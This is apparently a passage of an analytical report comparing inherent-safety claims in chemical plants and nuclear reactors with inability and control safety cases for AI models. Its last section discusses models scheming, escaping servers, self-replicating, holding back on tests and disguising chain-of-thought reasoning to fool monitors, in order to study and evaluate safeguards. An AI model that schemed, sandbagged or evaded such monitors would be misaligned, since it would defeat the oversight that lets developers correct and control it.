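An inability claim about an AI model also has to specify which hazard it covers. A developer might have good evidence that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, but that evidence would have no bearing on whether the model could write malicious software. Shortening the claim to "the model is safe" would be the mistake that chemical engineers meant to prevent by saying "inherently safer" instead of "inherently safe".

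### When removing a hazard moves it or exchanges it

A company can reduce a hazard on its own site by moving some of it elsewhere. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant that replaces a large storage tank with a small one. The small tank may not hold a full rail car's load, in which case the company has to bring the chemical in by lorry. A rail car holds roughly ten times as much as a lorry.

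Suppose that the plant uses 900 tonnes a year. It could receive ten rail cars of 90 tonnes or a hundred lorries of 9 tonnes. If each rail journey has a chance *p* of losing its whole load, and each road journey a chance *q*, the expected loss in a year is

10 × 90 × *p* = 900*p* tonnes by rail, and 100 × 9 × *q* = 900*q* tonnes by road.

The lorries carry the same total load as the rail cars, so their expected release in tonnes is larger whenever a lorry is more likely than a rail car to have an accident. But tonnes are a crude measure of harm. When the chances are equal, the lorries have ten times as many accidents, each a tenth as large, and ten small leaks may do less harm than one large one if the small leaks never reach a school. Which is safer depends on the route, as the Council says.

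A smaller tank also shifts risk from the plant's neighbours to people along the road. The plant has gas detectors and staff who know its few chemicals well, but a lorry can overturn anywhere, and the public emergency team that responds has to be ready for hundreds of chemicals. The company may only ever hear from the plant's neighbours.

Substitution can replace one hazard with another, as the history of refrigerants shows. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a household. Around 1930 chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. In the 1970s scientists worked out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them down. Some of the replacements spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Many household refrigerators now contain isobutane, which does little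 harm to either but is flammable. Manufacturers limit that hazard by minimising the quantity, since a refrigerator needs only a small amount.

The chemists who introduced CFCs were right about everything they had checked, but for about forty years nobody had identified damage to the ozone layer as a hazard, and inspecting a refrigerator could not have revealed it. Removing a known hazard does not protect against hazards nobody has thought of. A barrier sometimes does, because a wall built to contain one gas will often contain another.

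Since a design change can trade one hazard for another, engineers would like a single score for inherent safety. The National Research Council lists more than thirty publications between 2002 and 2010 that proposed, extended or compared such methods, and reports no consensus on any of them. Many of the methods add up penalties for hazards such as fire, toxicity and pressure, so their designers have to decide how much weight each hazard gets. The reasons for those weights are often unclear. Fire and toxic hazards can each be estimated quite well, but comparing them takes a value judgement.

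### What an outsider can measure

Engineers can't agree on a score for the whole plant, but a claim about a single inventory is unusually easy to check. An inspector can find out how much MIC is on a site by reading the gauge on the tank or weighing its contents. She can also compare the plant's records of how much it made and how much it used. The size of the tank sets an upper limit, since a five-tonne tank can't hold forty tonnes. None of these checks requires her to trust the company's account of how carefully it trains its operators.

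An inspector who visited Bhopal while the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all running would have learned little about how well protected the plant would be on the night the tank overheated, because employees could switch each system off and did. To vouch for those systems, she would have needed to know how managers would behave months later.

CCPS calls a process inherently safer only if the reduction in hazard is "permanent and inseparable" from the process. A company can halve its stock of a chemical by installing a tank half the size or by telling operators to fill the old one only halfway. Both methods leave the same quantity in the tank, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes a fill limit as a procedural measure. An operator can break that limit in an afternoon, whereas installing a larger tank takes a construction project that an inspector would notice.

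The inspector also relies on knowledge from outside the plant. Toxicologists have established roughly how much MIC harms a person, and engineers can estimate how far a cloud of it will travel. From these and the number of tonnes stored, she can estimate an upper limit on the harm a release could cause. If that limit is low enough, the safety argument is nearly finished, at least for that chemical at that site, though she should still check whether there is a second tank.

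In a chemical plant, the three meanings of "stronger" tend to agree. A small inventory of hazardous material is preferable to a large one behind good protection, it limits the harm even when the protection fails, and outsiders can verify it with fairly simple instruments. That verification depends on the instruments, which the ranking of measures doesn't supply. AI developers have no comparable gauge of what a model can do. A developer who appeals to inherently safer design can therefore claim the first two advantages, but needs another source of evidence that outsiders can check.

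### What regulators have required

Regulators in the United States have mostly asked companies to consider inherently safer design without making them adopt it. New Jersey, under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, and Contra Costa County in California both require hazardous plants to consider it. The EPA, which runs the national programme for preventing chemical accidents, asked for comments on a similar requirement in 1995. It introduced one in 2017 for parts of the paper, petroleum and chemical industries, and withdrew it in 2019.

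In March 2024 the EPA brought the requirement back in a stricter form. Oil refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most heavily regulated processes had to analyse safer technologies and alternatives. Some of them, including plants close to one another and plants that had recently had an accident, also had to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable. These plants had to put in place at least one practicable passive measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that protected people about as well. Even this stricter rule did not require plants to adopt inherently safer designs, the top level of the ranking.

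The EPA now wants to withdraw most of this. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February, would drop the analysis for existing plants and keep an initial evaluation for newly designed and built processes. According to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, industry had argued in earlier rounds that such analyses are far more useful for new plants than for existing ones. Kletz would have accepted part of this argument, since he was writing about the design of new plants. But the exemption would also cover a plant like the one at Institute, whose owners had known of processes that needed less MIC.

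The EPA's main argument is that it lacks specific data showing that the 2024 requirements would reduce accidents. Accidents at the plants in the programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, or from about 12 to 7 per thousand plants, and the EPA infers that many companies already had successful prevention programmes. In 2019 it had found that places with rules of this kind did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. By 2022 it had decided that New Jersey's numbers were too small to support a conclusion, because the relevant industries there had between zero and two accidents a year.

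Such small numbers are weak evidence of whether a rule works. Suppose that New Jersey would have had one accident a year without its rule, and that the rule halved the rate. The expected number of accidents over ten years would then be five instead of ten. But a state whose rate stayed at one a year would also have five or fewer accidents in about 7 per cent of decades, by chance. So a rule that prevented half of all accidents could easily look doubtful after ten years, and the effect of a weaker rule would be almost impossible to detect.

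Counting accidents also misses much of what inherently safer design is for. A smaller tank may leak as often as a large one, but its worst leak is smaller. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, reports 113 deaths in more than 2,800 incidents since 2004 at plants in the programme. The great majority of those incidents killed nobody, so we can learn little from their number about the rare disaster that Kletz had in mind. The EPA is right that nobody has shown that these rules prevent accidents, but even if they do, the same data could hardly have shown it.

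The proposal was still not final in late September 2026, when Earthjustice was urging the EPA to change course. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane expects a final rule before the end of the year. Until the EPA issues one, the 2024 requirements remain in effect, and existing plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply with them.

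## What "inherently safe" can mean for a nuclear reactor

Chemical engineers say "inherently safer" because they don't think any process can be inherently safe. In the 1980s, designers began to describe new nuclear reactors as inherently or passively safe, often meaning different things. Nuclear engineers kept the term "inherently safe" but defined it so strictly that nothing that can fail qualifies, and they asked anyone who used it to name the hazard they meant. Operators have also tested some of these claims directly by switching off a reactor's cooling and observing what happened.

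### The hazards of a reactor

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms, and a coolant such as water, helium or liquid sodium carries the heat away. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Operators adjust this chain reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In an emergency the rods go all the way in at once, which engineers call a scram.

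A scram stops the chain reaction but not all of the heat. Fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 per cent of full power and is still around half a per cent a day later. In a large plant that produces 3,000 MW of heat, half a per cent is 15 MW, enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day. At Fukushima in 2011 the running reactors had all shut down before the tsunami arrived, but three of them melted because their operators could no longer remove the decay heat.

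Another hazard is excess reactivity. Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. A reactor that runs for a year or more between refuellings starts with more fuel than a steady reaction needs, and control rods and other absorbers offset the surplus. If a rod comes out by mistake, the power can surge. In *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also includes among the hazards the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and violent chemical reactions can release.

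Designers can reduce some of these hazards. For instance, a reactor that is refuelled while running needs a smaller surplus. But the reaction that makes the heat also makes the fission products, so a reactor cannot produce power without them. The IAEA concluded that eliminating every hazard appears impossible in a reactor of any practical size, and that nobody should call a whole plant or reactor "inherently safe" without qualification.

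### Naming the hazard

The IAEA's definitions began with a meeting of 25 people from 12 countries in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988. One participant, an American engineer, described the meeting in Forsberg (1988), *Report of Foreign Travel by C. W. Forsberg*. The early papers conflicted, so the group went through the terms one at a time until it reached a rough consensus. It advised against "inherently safe reactor" because ordinary readers would take it to mean 100 per cent safe. It accepted the phrase with a qualification such as "against fire".

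A smaller group of consultants then revised the definitions in Vienna. The published version defines an inherent safety characteristic as safety achieved by eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of material and design concept. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong in an accident. The IAEA treats such a characteristic as absolute, meaning it cannot fail. If the hazard remains, the plant needs engineered safety systems, which can always fail, even if the chance is very small.

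Some of those engineered systems are passive, meaning that they need no outside power, signal or force and rely on natural laws, the properties of materials, and energy stored inside them. For example, a water tank above the reactor can drain into it by gravity. A power cut won't stop the water, but a corroded pipe or a valve left closed after maintenance might.

The consultants made the definition of "inherent" stricter than the one from Västerås. The 1988 draft covered features that keep a plant safe through the laws of nature alone, as long as the plant's original configuration stays the same. The final 1991 version instead requires that no change of configuration, from inside or outside, can make the plant unsafe. A core that is safe only because of its shape would have qualified under the draft, but it doesn't under the 1991 version if an earthquake could bend it.

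Defining an inability claim about an AI model involves a similar choice. A developer can claim that the model cannot do something as it stands, or that it still could not after someone modified it. Clymer and colleagues chose the stricter definition, writing that an inability claim should still hold if the model's weights were published.

The consultants credited Kletz's work on chemical plants with helping shape their definition, but they use "inherent safety" more narrowly than he did. Halving the fission products in a reactor reduces the hazard without eliminating it, so under the IAEA's definition the reactor gains no inherent safety characteristic, although a chemical engineer would call it inherently safer.

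The consultants also wanted definitions that an engineer could apply without a computer model, because the result of a calculation depends on its assumptions. They would reject any definition that would have let someone call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe, using only what people knew before the accidents there.

### Degrees of passivity

A safety system has to detect that something is wrong, switch into its protective state, and stay there. The IAEA calls it passive if it can do all this without outside help. Some systems come close but need a signal to start, so the consultants divided passive systems into four categories.

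| Category | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing moves, apart from unavoidable changes such as thermal expansion | The cladding, or sealed casing, around the fuel |
| B | A fluid moves because of heat and pressure in the system | Water that carries off decay heat by natural circulation |
| C | Mechanical parts also move, without outside power or signals | A spring-loaded relief valve |
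| D | An automatic signal and stored energy start the process, which then runs by itself | Control rods that fall by gravity after an automatic trip |

A chemical engineer would probably call a Category D system active, like an automatic sprinkler. So when a nuclear company calls its emergency cooling passive, the system may still depend on a battery, a sensor and a valve.

The group at Västerås had first defined passive components as those with no moving parts, with possible exceptions. Some members were reluctant to count check valves, which let fluid flow only one way, because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The consultants decided that "passive" should describe how a component works, not how reliable it is, because the reliability of both active and passive components depends on their design and maintenance. They warned that the word has "a connotation of superior performance"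 that engineers must justify case by case, by looking at how the system performs in bad conditions, whether its parts corrode or deform over the years, and whether it can be tested.

Cladding is in the highest category, but much of it failed at Three Mile Island in 1979 after the core lost its water. Natural circulation needs no pump, but it pushes water with much less force than a pump does, so a pocket of trapped gas can stop it. The IAEA adds that active systems allow more precise control, which operators may want during an accident, and that a system in a lower category is not necessarily less desirable.

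### The EBR-II tests

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a reactor in Idaho, cooled by liquid sodium and run by Argonne National Laboratory. It produced 62.5 MW of heat, about a fiftieth as much as a large commercial reactor. On 3 April 1986 its operators cut off the cooling twice, after arranging that the usual scram (emergency shutdown) would not stop the reactor. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) described the results in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*.

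In the first test the operators switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. The core heated up and its materials expanded, which let more neutrons escape, so the chain reaction died away. According to *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012), the temperature rose briefly to a "high, but acceptable" level. In the second test the core's pumps kept running, but the operators stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat from the reactor to the steam generator. The reactor shut itself down by the time the sodium entering the core had warmed by about 42 °C.

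The figure of 42 °C follows from two measured properties of the reactor. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, one dollar being the surplus at which the power can run away within a fraction of a second. When EBR-II went from full power to zero, its fuel cooled, and this added 0.30 dollars of reactivity. Each degree Fahrenheit by which the incoming sodium warmed took away 0.004 dollars. The chain reaction stops when the warming has cancelled the effect of the cooler fuel, which gives

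0.30 ÷ 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C.

(Planchon and colleagues also print the second property as 0.0022 dollars per degree Celsius. They seem to have divided by 1.8 instead of multiplying, but their Fahrenheit figures are consistent.)

The result depended on the choice of fuel. EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well, so it runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Most power reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly and gets much hotter, so it adds more reactivity when it cools. If EBR-II's fuel had added three times as much reactivity, the sodium would have had to warm by 125 °C before the reactor stopped. Planchon and colleagues said that oxide-fuelled reactors of this type tend to respond much less favourably.

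The team worked up to these results gradually. It ran nineteen tests in which the pumps stopped without a scram, beginning in May 1985 at 17 per cent of full power, and compared the measured temperatures with its predictions. It also changed the coolant flow by up to 30 per cent in either direction during normal running to check that the power responded as the computer model predicted. By the final test, the team had a theory of why the reactor would shut down, small experiments on each part of the theory, and increasingly severe trials of the whole theory. I can't think of many safety claims in any industry with better support.

 

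The preparations also show the limits of the claim. The predicted worst-case cladding temperature for the final pump test was 802 °C, above the normal limit of 715 °C for events expected to happen occasionally. To justify a higher limit, the team heated fuel samples in a furnace and heated one assembly in the reactor until it failed. It also kept the pumps connected to their heavy motor-generator sets, so they took about 95 seconds to stop. Its analysis showed that if the pumps had stopped quickly at high power, the reactor would have needed a scram to stay within its temperature limits.

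For this reason the team fitted a special scram that would trip if the core got too hot. The team also cut power to the control rod motors, because a rod withdrawn during a pump test could have added more reactivity than the expansion took away. These precautions were sensible, and the reactor didn't need the special scram, but they mean that the pump test was evidence about only one kind of accident, in which the pumps stop slowly. Under the IAEA's later definitions the protection was passive, since it relied on energy stored in spinning machinery and could fail if that machinery seized.

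Planchon and colleagues concluded that engineers can make a sodium-cooled reactor inherently safe "for severe undercooling accidents", and left surges in power to later experiments. Idaho National Laboratory's later *Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* omits this limit. It credits the tests with demonstrating the inherent safety of a whole reactor concept and with simulating the failures behind the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl meltdowns. Falling coolant flow helped to set off the Chernobyl accident, 23 days after the tests, but the accident was a surge in power, a kind of accident the EBR-II team had not yet tested.

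### The cooling tests at Shidaowan

The HTR-PM, at Shidaowan in Shandong, China, is a commercial plant with two reactors that can each produce 250 MW of heat. Its fuel is a pile of graphite pebbles 6 cm across. Each pebble contains 10,000 to 20,000 particles of uranium dioxide about a millimetre wide, with coatings of carbon and silicon carbide that withstand very high temperatures. Helium flows through the pile and carries off the heat.

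Decay heat is meant to escape from the core without pumps, which is possible only because the reactors are small. *The High Temperature Gas-cooled Reactor* (Kugeler, Nabielek and Buckthorpe, 2017) traces the idea to the accident at Three Mile Island, after which designers limited such reactors to between 200 and 600 MW of heat. A core produces decay heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If every dimension doubled and the power per cubic metre stayed the same, the core would produce eight times the heat but have four times the surface, so each square metre would have to pass twice as much heat.

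In August and September 2023 engineers tested each reactor by cutting its power supply. The helium blowers and the pumps that supply the steam generators stopped, and the engineers closed off the steam generators so that no heat could leave through them, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* by GRS, Germany's expert organisation for reactor safety. The reactors cooled down without further action, and New Atlas reported that temperatures stabilised in about 35 hours. The Chinese team claimed in the journal *Joule* to have shown "commercial-scale inherent safety for the first time", as quoted by the American Nuclear Society.

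The tests were good evidence that decay heat can escape from a reactor of this size unaided, but they covered less than some reports suggested. IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown-proof nuclear reactor* reported that the reactors were running at full power, but GRS gives the figure as 200 MW, or 80 per cent of full power. According to one headline, the plant had demonstrated safety against a loss of coolant, but the helium stayed in the reactor, and the engineers controlled its pressure to protect the equipment. GRS thinks simple calculations can show that passive cooling is sufficient even if the helium escapes, but the tests did not show this.

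The power cut also triggered a scram, so the control rods helped stop the chain reaction. Japanese engineers tried a harder test on a smaller helium-cooled reactor, at 9 MW and 30 MW. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*, they stopped the helium and disabled the systems that control reactivity. The chain reaction restarted before the reactor settled into a stable state. The Japanese tests are therefore better evidence that this family of reactors can control its own power, while the Chinese tests are better evidence about cooling at commercial scale.

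GRS accepts that a core meltdown in the HTR-PM should be physically impossible, but applies the IAEA's rule and says that the plant "is not an inherently safe reactor". Air could get in and damage the graphite, although a serious early inflow would take two leaks at once. A broken steam generator tube would let steam into the core, because the steam side of the plant is at a higher pressure than the helium side. The steam could raise the reactivity and corrode the graphite. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and provided ways to isolate it and release its pressure, but these safeguards do not remove the hazard from the design.

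The designers also left out some protections. Zhe Dong of Tsinghua University, who worked on the tests, told reporters that the plant has no emergency core cooling system "due to the inherent safety". It also lacks the pressure-tight containment building that surrounds most water-cooled reactors. The coatings on the fuel particles are meant to hold back the fission products, and filters are meant to catch the small amounts that escape. If the claim about the fuel is right, the missing systems would have added cost and little safety. If it is wrong, the plant has fewer barriers than an ordinary reactor, so the claim needs better evidence than it would for a plant with more barriers.

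### The temperatures in the AVR

The AVR at Jülich, a German reactor of the same kind, shows how such a claim can be wrong without anyone noticing. It was the first pebble-bed reactor and produced 46 MW of heat. It ran from 1967 to 1988, at times heating its helium to 990 °C. Before it closed, its operators simulated a rapid loss of coolant in a five-day test, and the reactor came through safely.

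The operators couldn't put ordinary thermometers in the core because the slowly moving pebbles would have carried them away or broken them, so they relied on calculations. From 1986 they added 190 special pebbles containing wires that melt at different temperatures, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When a pebble came out, its melted wires indicated the highest temperature it had reached, but not where or when. If every wire had melted, the operators would learn only that the core had been hotter than the highest melting point.

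The results showed that parts of the core had been more than 200 °C hotter than calculated. Moormann's *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation* (2008) reports that the operators learned this only a year before the reactor closed, and then sharply reduced the helium temperature for safety reasons. The true maximum is still unknown. Temperatures also differed by up to 200 °C between sides of the core, and gas currents hotter than 1,100 °C flowed above it.

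Strontium and caesium, two of the more dangerous fission products, had meanwhile leaked out of the fuel and contaminated the cooling circuit. Moormann estimates that the contamination reached several per cent of the amount in the core, some orders of magnitude more than forecast. He argues that the main cause was heat rather than the poor fuel engineers had blamed, since metals such as caesium can pass slowly through intact coatings if the fuel stays too hot for too long. Much of what escaped had settled on graphite dust, which a sudden loss of pressure could blow out of the circuit.

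Moormann concluded that pebble-bed reactors need a gas-tight containment even if their cores don't overheat. He admitted that he had focused on the problems and left out the well-known advantages. Supporters of the design can reply that the AVR was unusual. *The Re-Evaluation of the AVR Melt-Wire Experiment Using Modern Methods* (2008) notes that people often attribute the discrepancy both to special features of the AVR, such as control-rod housings that stuck out into the core, and to pebble beds in general. The HTR-PM also heats its helium to only 750 °C. By Moormann's own estimate, modern fuel in the AVR would have cut the strontium contamination by a factor of 10 to 30.

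These replies weaken the case against the HTR-PM, but measurement is still difficult. Suppose engineers calculate a peak accident temperature of 1,450 °C for fuel that holds its fission products up to 1,600 °C. An unnoticed error of 200 °C would exceed the margin. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the peak depends more on decay heat than on the starting temperature. But until someone checks the calculation against measurements, it is the only support for the claim.

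When the special pebbles came out of the AVR, the operators learned more about the conditions its fuel was in, but the fuel's properties had not changed. For about twenty years nobody had been able to read the temperature inside the core. A developer who says what an AI model cannot do is in much the same position as those operators.

### The British draft principles

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. It published a draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), and took comments until 18 September. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final edition, so the wording may still change.

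Under the draft, a nuclear facility should aim for an inherently safe design, as far as its purpose allows. ONR defines this as a design that eliminates hazards or ensures the harm cannot happen. It recommends the chemical engineers' methods of minimising and moderating, applied to harmful substances and to the energy in the process. ONR applies "inherently safe" to a whole design, which the IAEA advised against, but uses it as an aim rather than a description of any plant. Where a design cannot meet that aim, it should tolerate faults, so that a failure moves the plant towards a safer state or changes its condition only slowly. EBR-II's response to the loss of its pumps would be a good example.

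ONR then ranks the remaining safety measures. Passive measures come first, followed by active systems that start automatically, active systems that a person has to start, and administrative measures such as procedures. ONR gives this order because it expects measures with many passive features to be more reliable "in general", wording which allows that a particular passive system may be unreliable.

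A note under the ranking warns inspectors against a misreading. Having a measure from the top of the list does not rule out providing others lower down, if they can contribute to defence in depth. Defence in depth means several independent barriers, and ONR describes five levels of it:

- sound design and construction to prevent faults
- controls and alarms to catch abnormal operation
- safety systems to stop a fault from becoming an accident
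- measures to limit a severe accident
- emergency response after a release

Each level should be able to compensate for the failure of the one before it. Under this note, an operator could not justify having no containment building just by pointing out that coated fuel is passive and ranks higher. The operator would have to show that the building would add too little protection to be worth providing. So even in the industry with the strictest definition of "inherent", designers can use the ranking to decide which safeguards to prefer, but not when they can stop adding them.

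### Practical elimination

ONR wants operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. A large release would need protective action off the site without limits of time or area, and an early release would happen before people nearby could be protected.

The draft allows the operator to show this in two ways. The operator can show that the sequence is physically impossible, or show with a high degree of confidence that its safety measures make the sequence extremely unlikely. The second way requires evidence of a very low frequency, suitable measures across the first four levels of defence in depth, and both probabilistic and engineering arguments.

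These two routes are close to an inability claim and a safeguard claim about AI, and they lead to the same regulatory conclusion. ONR asks for more kinds of evidence on the second route, perhaps because it regards impossibility as the stronger claim, or perhaps only because an argument from safeguards has more parts to check. An operator who chooses the first route still has to prove the impossibility, and the fuel coatings in the AVR show that people can be wrong about what a barrier will hold in the conditions it meets.

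Operating experience alone can't prove that a severe accident is extremely unlikely. For accidents that would kill a hundred people or more, the benchmark in ONR's draft is a chance below 1 in 100,000 a year at a site, and inspectors stop asking for improvements once the chance is below 1 in 10 million. If such accidents happen at a rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Even if none of them had ever had such an accident, that record would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 20,000, which is fifteen times the higher threshold and 1,500 times the lower one.

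Operators fill the gap by analysing how each barrier could fail and whether one cause could defeat several at once. ONR expects this analysis to be more rigorous where the risk is higher, and lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard where the risk is uncertain. An operator with a small radioactive inventory and a simple argument therefore has less to prove than one with a large inventory, whichever route it takes.

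## How inability and safeguard claims about AI are argued

AI developers argue mainly from tests, whether they claim that a model is incapable of some harm or that safeguards will prevent it. They have no theory of what a model can do that is comparable to the physical laws and calculations a nuclear operator can cite when claiming that an accident is physically impossible. Clymer and colleagues broke both of the developers' arguments down into steps, and much of the later work on AI safety cases starts from their breakdown.

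### From a failed test to an inability claim

The inability argument begins with a red team, people who try to think like attackers. The team lists the ways the model, or somebody using it, could cause the harm if the model were unrestricted. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, a model copies itself across the internet and earns money until it has a good deal of wealth.

It would be reckless to let a model try this, so the red team designs proxy tasks. A proxy task is safe to run, and a model that could cause the harm would also be able to do the task. The proxy in this example is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, with a web browser and no human help. The reasoning then goes like this:

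1. If the model could cause the harm in this way, it could do the proxy task.
2. The model cannot do the proxy task.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm in this way.

Step 1 is true only if the proxy is easier than the harm. If the red team asked the model to run a profitable company for a year, the model could fail and still earn enough to support itself. A proxy can also be too easy. A current model could probably open the account, so the developer would need a harder test or a different kind of argument, even if the model were far from being able to support itself.

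Step 2 takes most of the work. One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the model to fail even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at the task. The developer trains the model on records of red team members doing the task themselves. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts, is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may never have found a good approach to be rewarded for. The developer also has to argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, and the assumptions behind that argument are still poorly understood.

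The argument also needs two claims about the world outside the test. The first is that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, although it may learn from its conversations, and anyone with a copy of the weights could train it further. The second is that the red team is about as good at finding routes to harm as the model's users will be, although it is bound to miss some. Clymer and colleagues worry most about scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools or a method for working through a problem, because better scaffolding has made existing models much more capable.

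They suggest two ways to deal with this. The developer can demonstrate a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If it manages only the simplest ones, better scaffolding is unlikely to make up the difference. Alternatively, the developer can watch for progress and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. But nobody can withdraw a model whose weights have leaked, so the second approach makes the inability claim depend on a safeguard. The claim then no longer covers stolen weights, and covering them was one of the main reasons to make it.

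Buhl and colleagues give figures for the margin in an illustrative safety case. Their hypothetical model took 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, and for further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computation. Once progress has used up these allowances, the developer has to write a new case. Unlike the capacity of a five-tonne tank, an inability claim of this sort can therefore expire.

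### What a control argument adds

Unlike an inability argument, a control argument holds only if the model's weights are secure and the control measures, such as monitoring or filters on requests and answers, restrict what the model does.

The rest of the argument follows the inability argument, except that the question is whether the model can get past the control measures. The red team lists ways of doing so, designs proxy tasks for them, and checks that the model still fails after fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that some users, and some copies of the model, are doing their best to cause a catastrophe, so a control argument of this kind doesn't rely on the model having good intentions.

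A safeguard claim about one AI model may depend on another model being trustworthy. In one example, an AI agent works for a user while a second model, the watchdog, checks what the agent does. The developer treats the user and the agent as untrustworthy and asks whether they could get something dangerous past the watchdog. This only helps if the watchdog is reliable, so the developer also has to argue that the watchdog is trustworthy.

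Compared with an inability argument, a control argument asks for less incapability and more of everything else. Causing harm while evading a monitor is harder than causing harm, so a model might be able to do the harm unwatched but unable to do it under the monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is 85 per cent sure that a model could not cause a harm when unrestricted, and 97 per cent sure that it could not do so past the control measures. If she is also 96 per cent sure that the weights are secure and 96 per cent sure that the measures work as designed, and these are independent, the control argument holds with probability

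0.97 × 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.89,

which is better than 0.85. If she were only 92 per cent sure of the weights and of the measures, the result would be 0.82, which is worse. So neither form of argument is more credible in general. (This doesn't upset the inequality P(A) ≤ P(B), since a deployment can also turn out safe because nobody tries to misuse the model.)

A red team is better placed to test control measures than raw ability, because it knows how the measures work, can try again as often as it likes, and can get help from AI systems. Clymer and colleagues think these advantages could let a red team keep up with moderately capable models, but perhaps not with systems whose work humans can no longer check.

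Developers can also combine the two arguments. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a safety case for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer first argues that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as escaping from its server, without writing out its reasoning. This is an inability claim about the model without its written reasoning. The developer then argues that a monitor reading the reasoning would catch any dangerous plan.

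Each half needs its own tests. To test the handicapped version, the developer must also stop the model from working things out in its answer to the user, and must allow for the finding that models can do better when they write meaningless filler text than when they write nothing. To test the monitor, the developer must check whether the model can disguise its reasoning. Schulz thinks the model should get every kind of help a prompt could give, because widely deployed models will probably come across papers that explain how to fool monitors.

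### An inability case that relied on oversight

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people are overseeing it.

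In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside team led by Stephen Barrett examined the case. The reviewers first looked for severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe financial harm.

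They then asked how far the test results supported the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities. Their method compares how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if true) ÷ P(result if false)

Suppose a harmless model would fail the stealth tests 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one would fail them half the time, perhaps because the tests were unrealistic or it was holding back. Failure would then be 1.9 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so a reviewer who started with even odds and saw the model fail would be about 66 per cent sure that it was harmless. The reviewers did not publish figures of this sort, because the inputs are too subjective and the tests overlap. They instead reported moderate support for the claim that the model did not robustly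 show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

Six people reviewed DeepMind's case, working about one day a week for three months with little contact with the company. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had meant it as research, but they judged it as if a deployment depended on it. That standard is severe for a research paper, but fair if someone wants to rely on the conclusion.

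In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude that DeepMind's "inability case" was arguably a control case. It covered use inside Google, where staff oversee the model, and it set a high bar for stealth on the grounds that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs. A company that buys access to the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it.

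Four people spent twelve weeks playing the staff of an imaginary firm that wanted a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Their safety case combined DeepMind's inability argument with physical limits on the robots that no software could override, and with checks on the agent's code, such as review by two engineers who hadn't seen the agent's explanation of the code. They then listed 18 doubts about the case. Eleven concerned the inability argument, which the team planned to drop.

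The count makes control look better than it was. DeepMind had published tests that the team could criticise, but the evidence for the checks on the code was still "to be gathered". The team also changed the decision the case was meant to support, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund the development of the controls.

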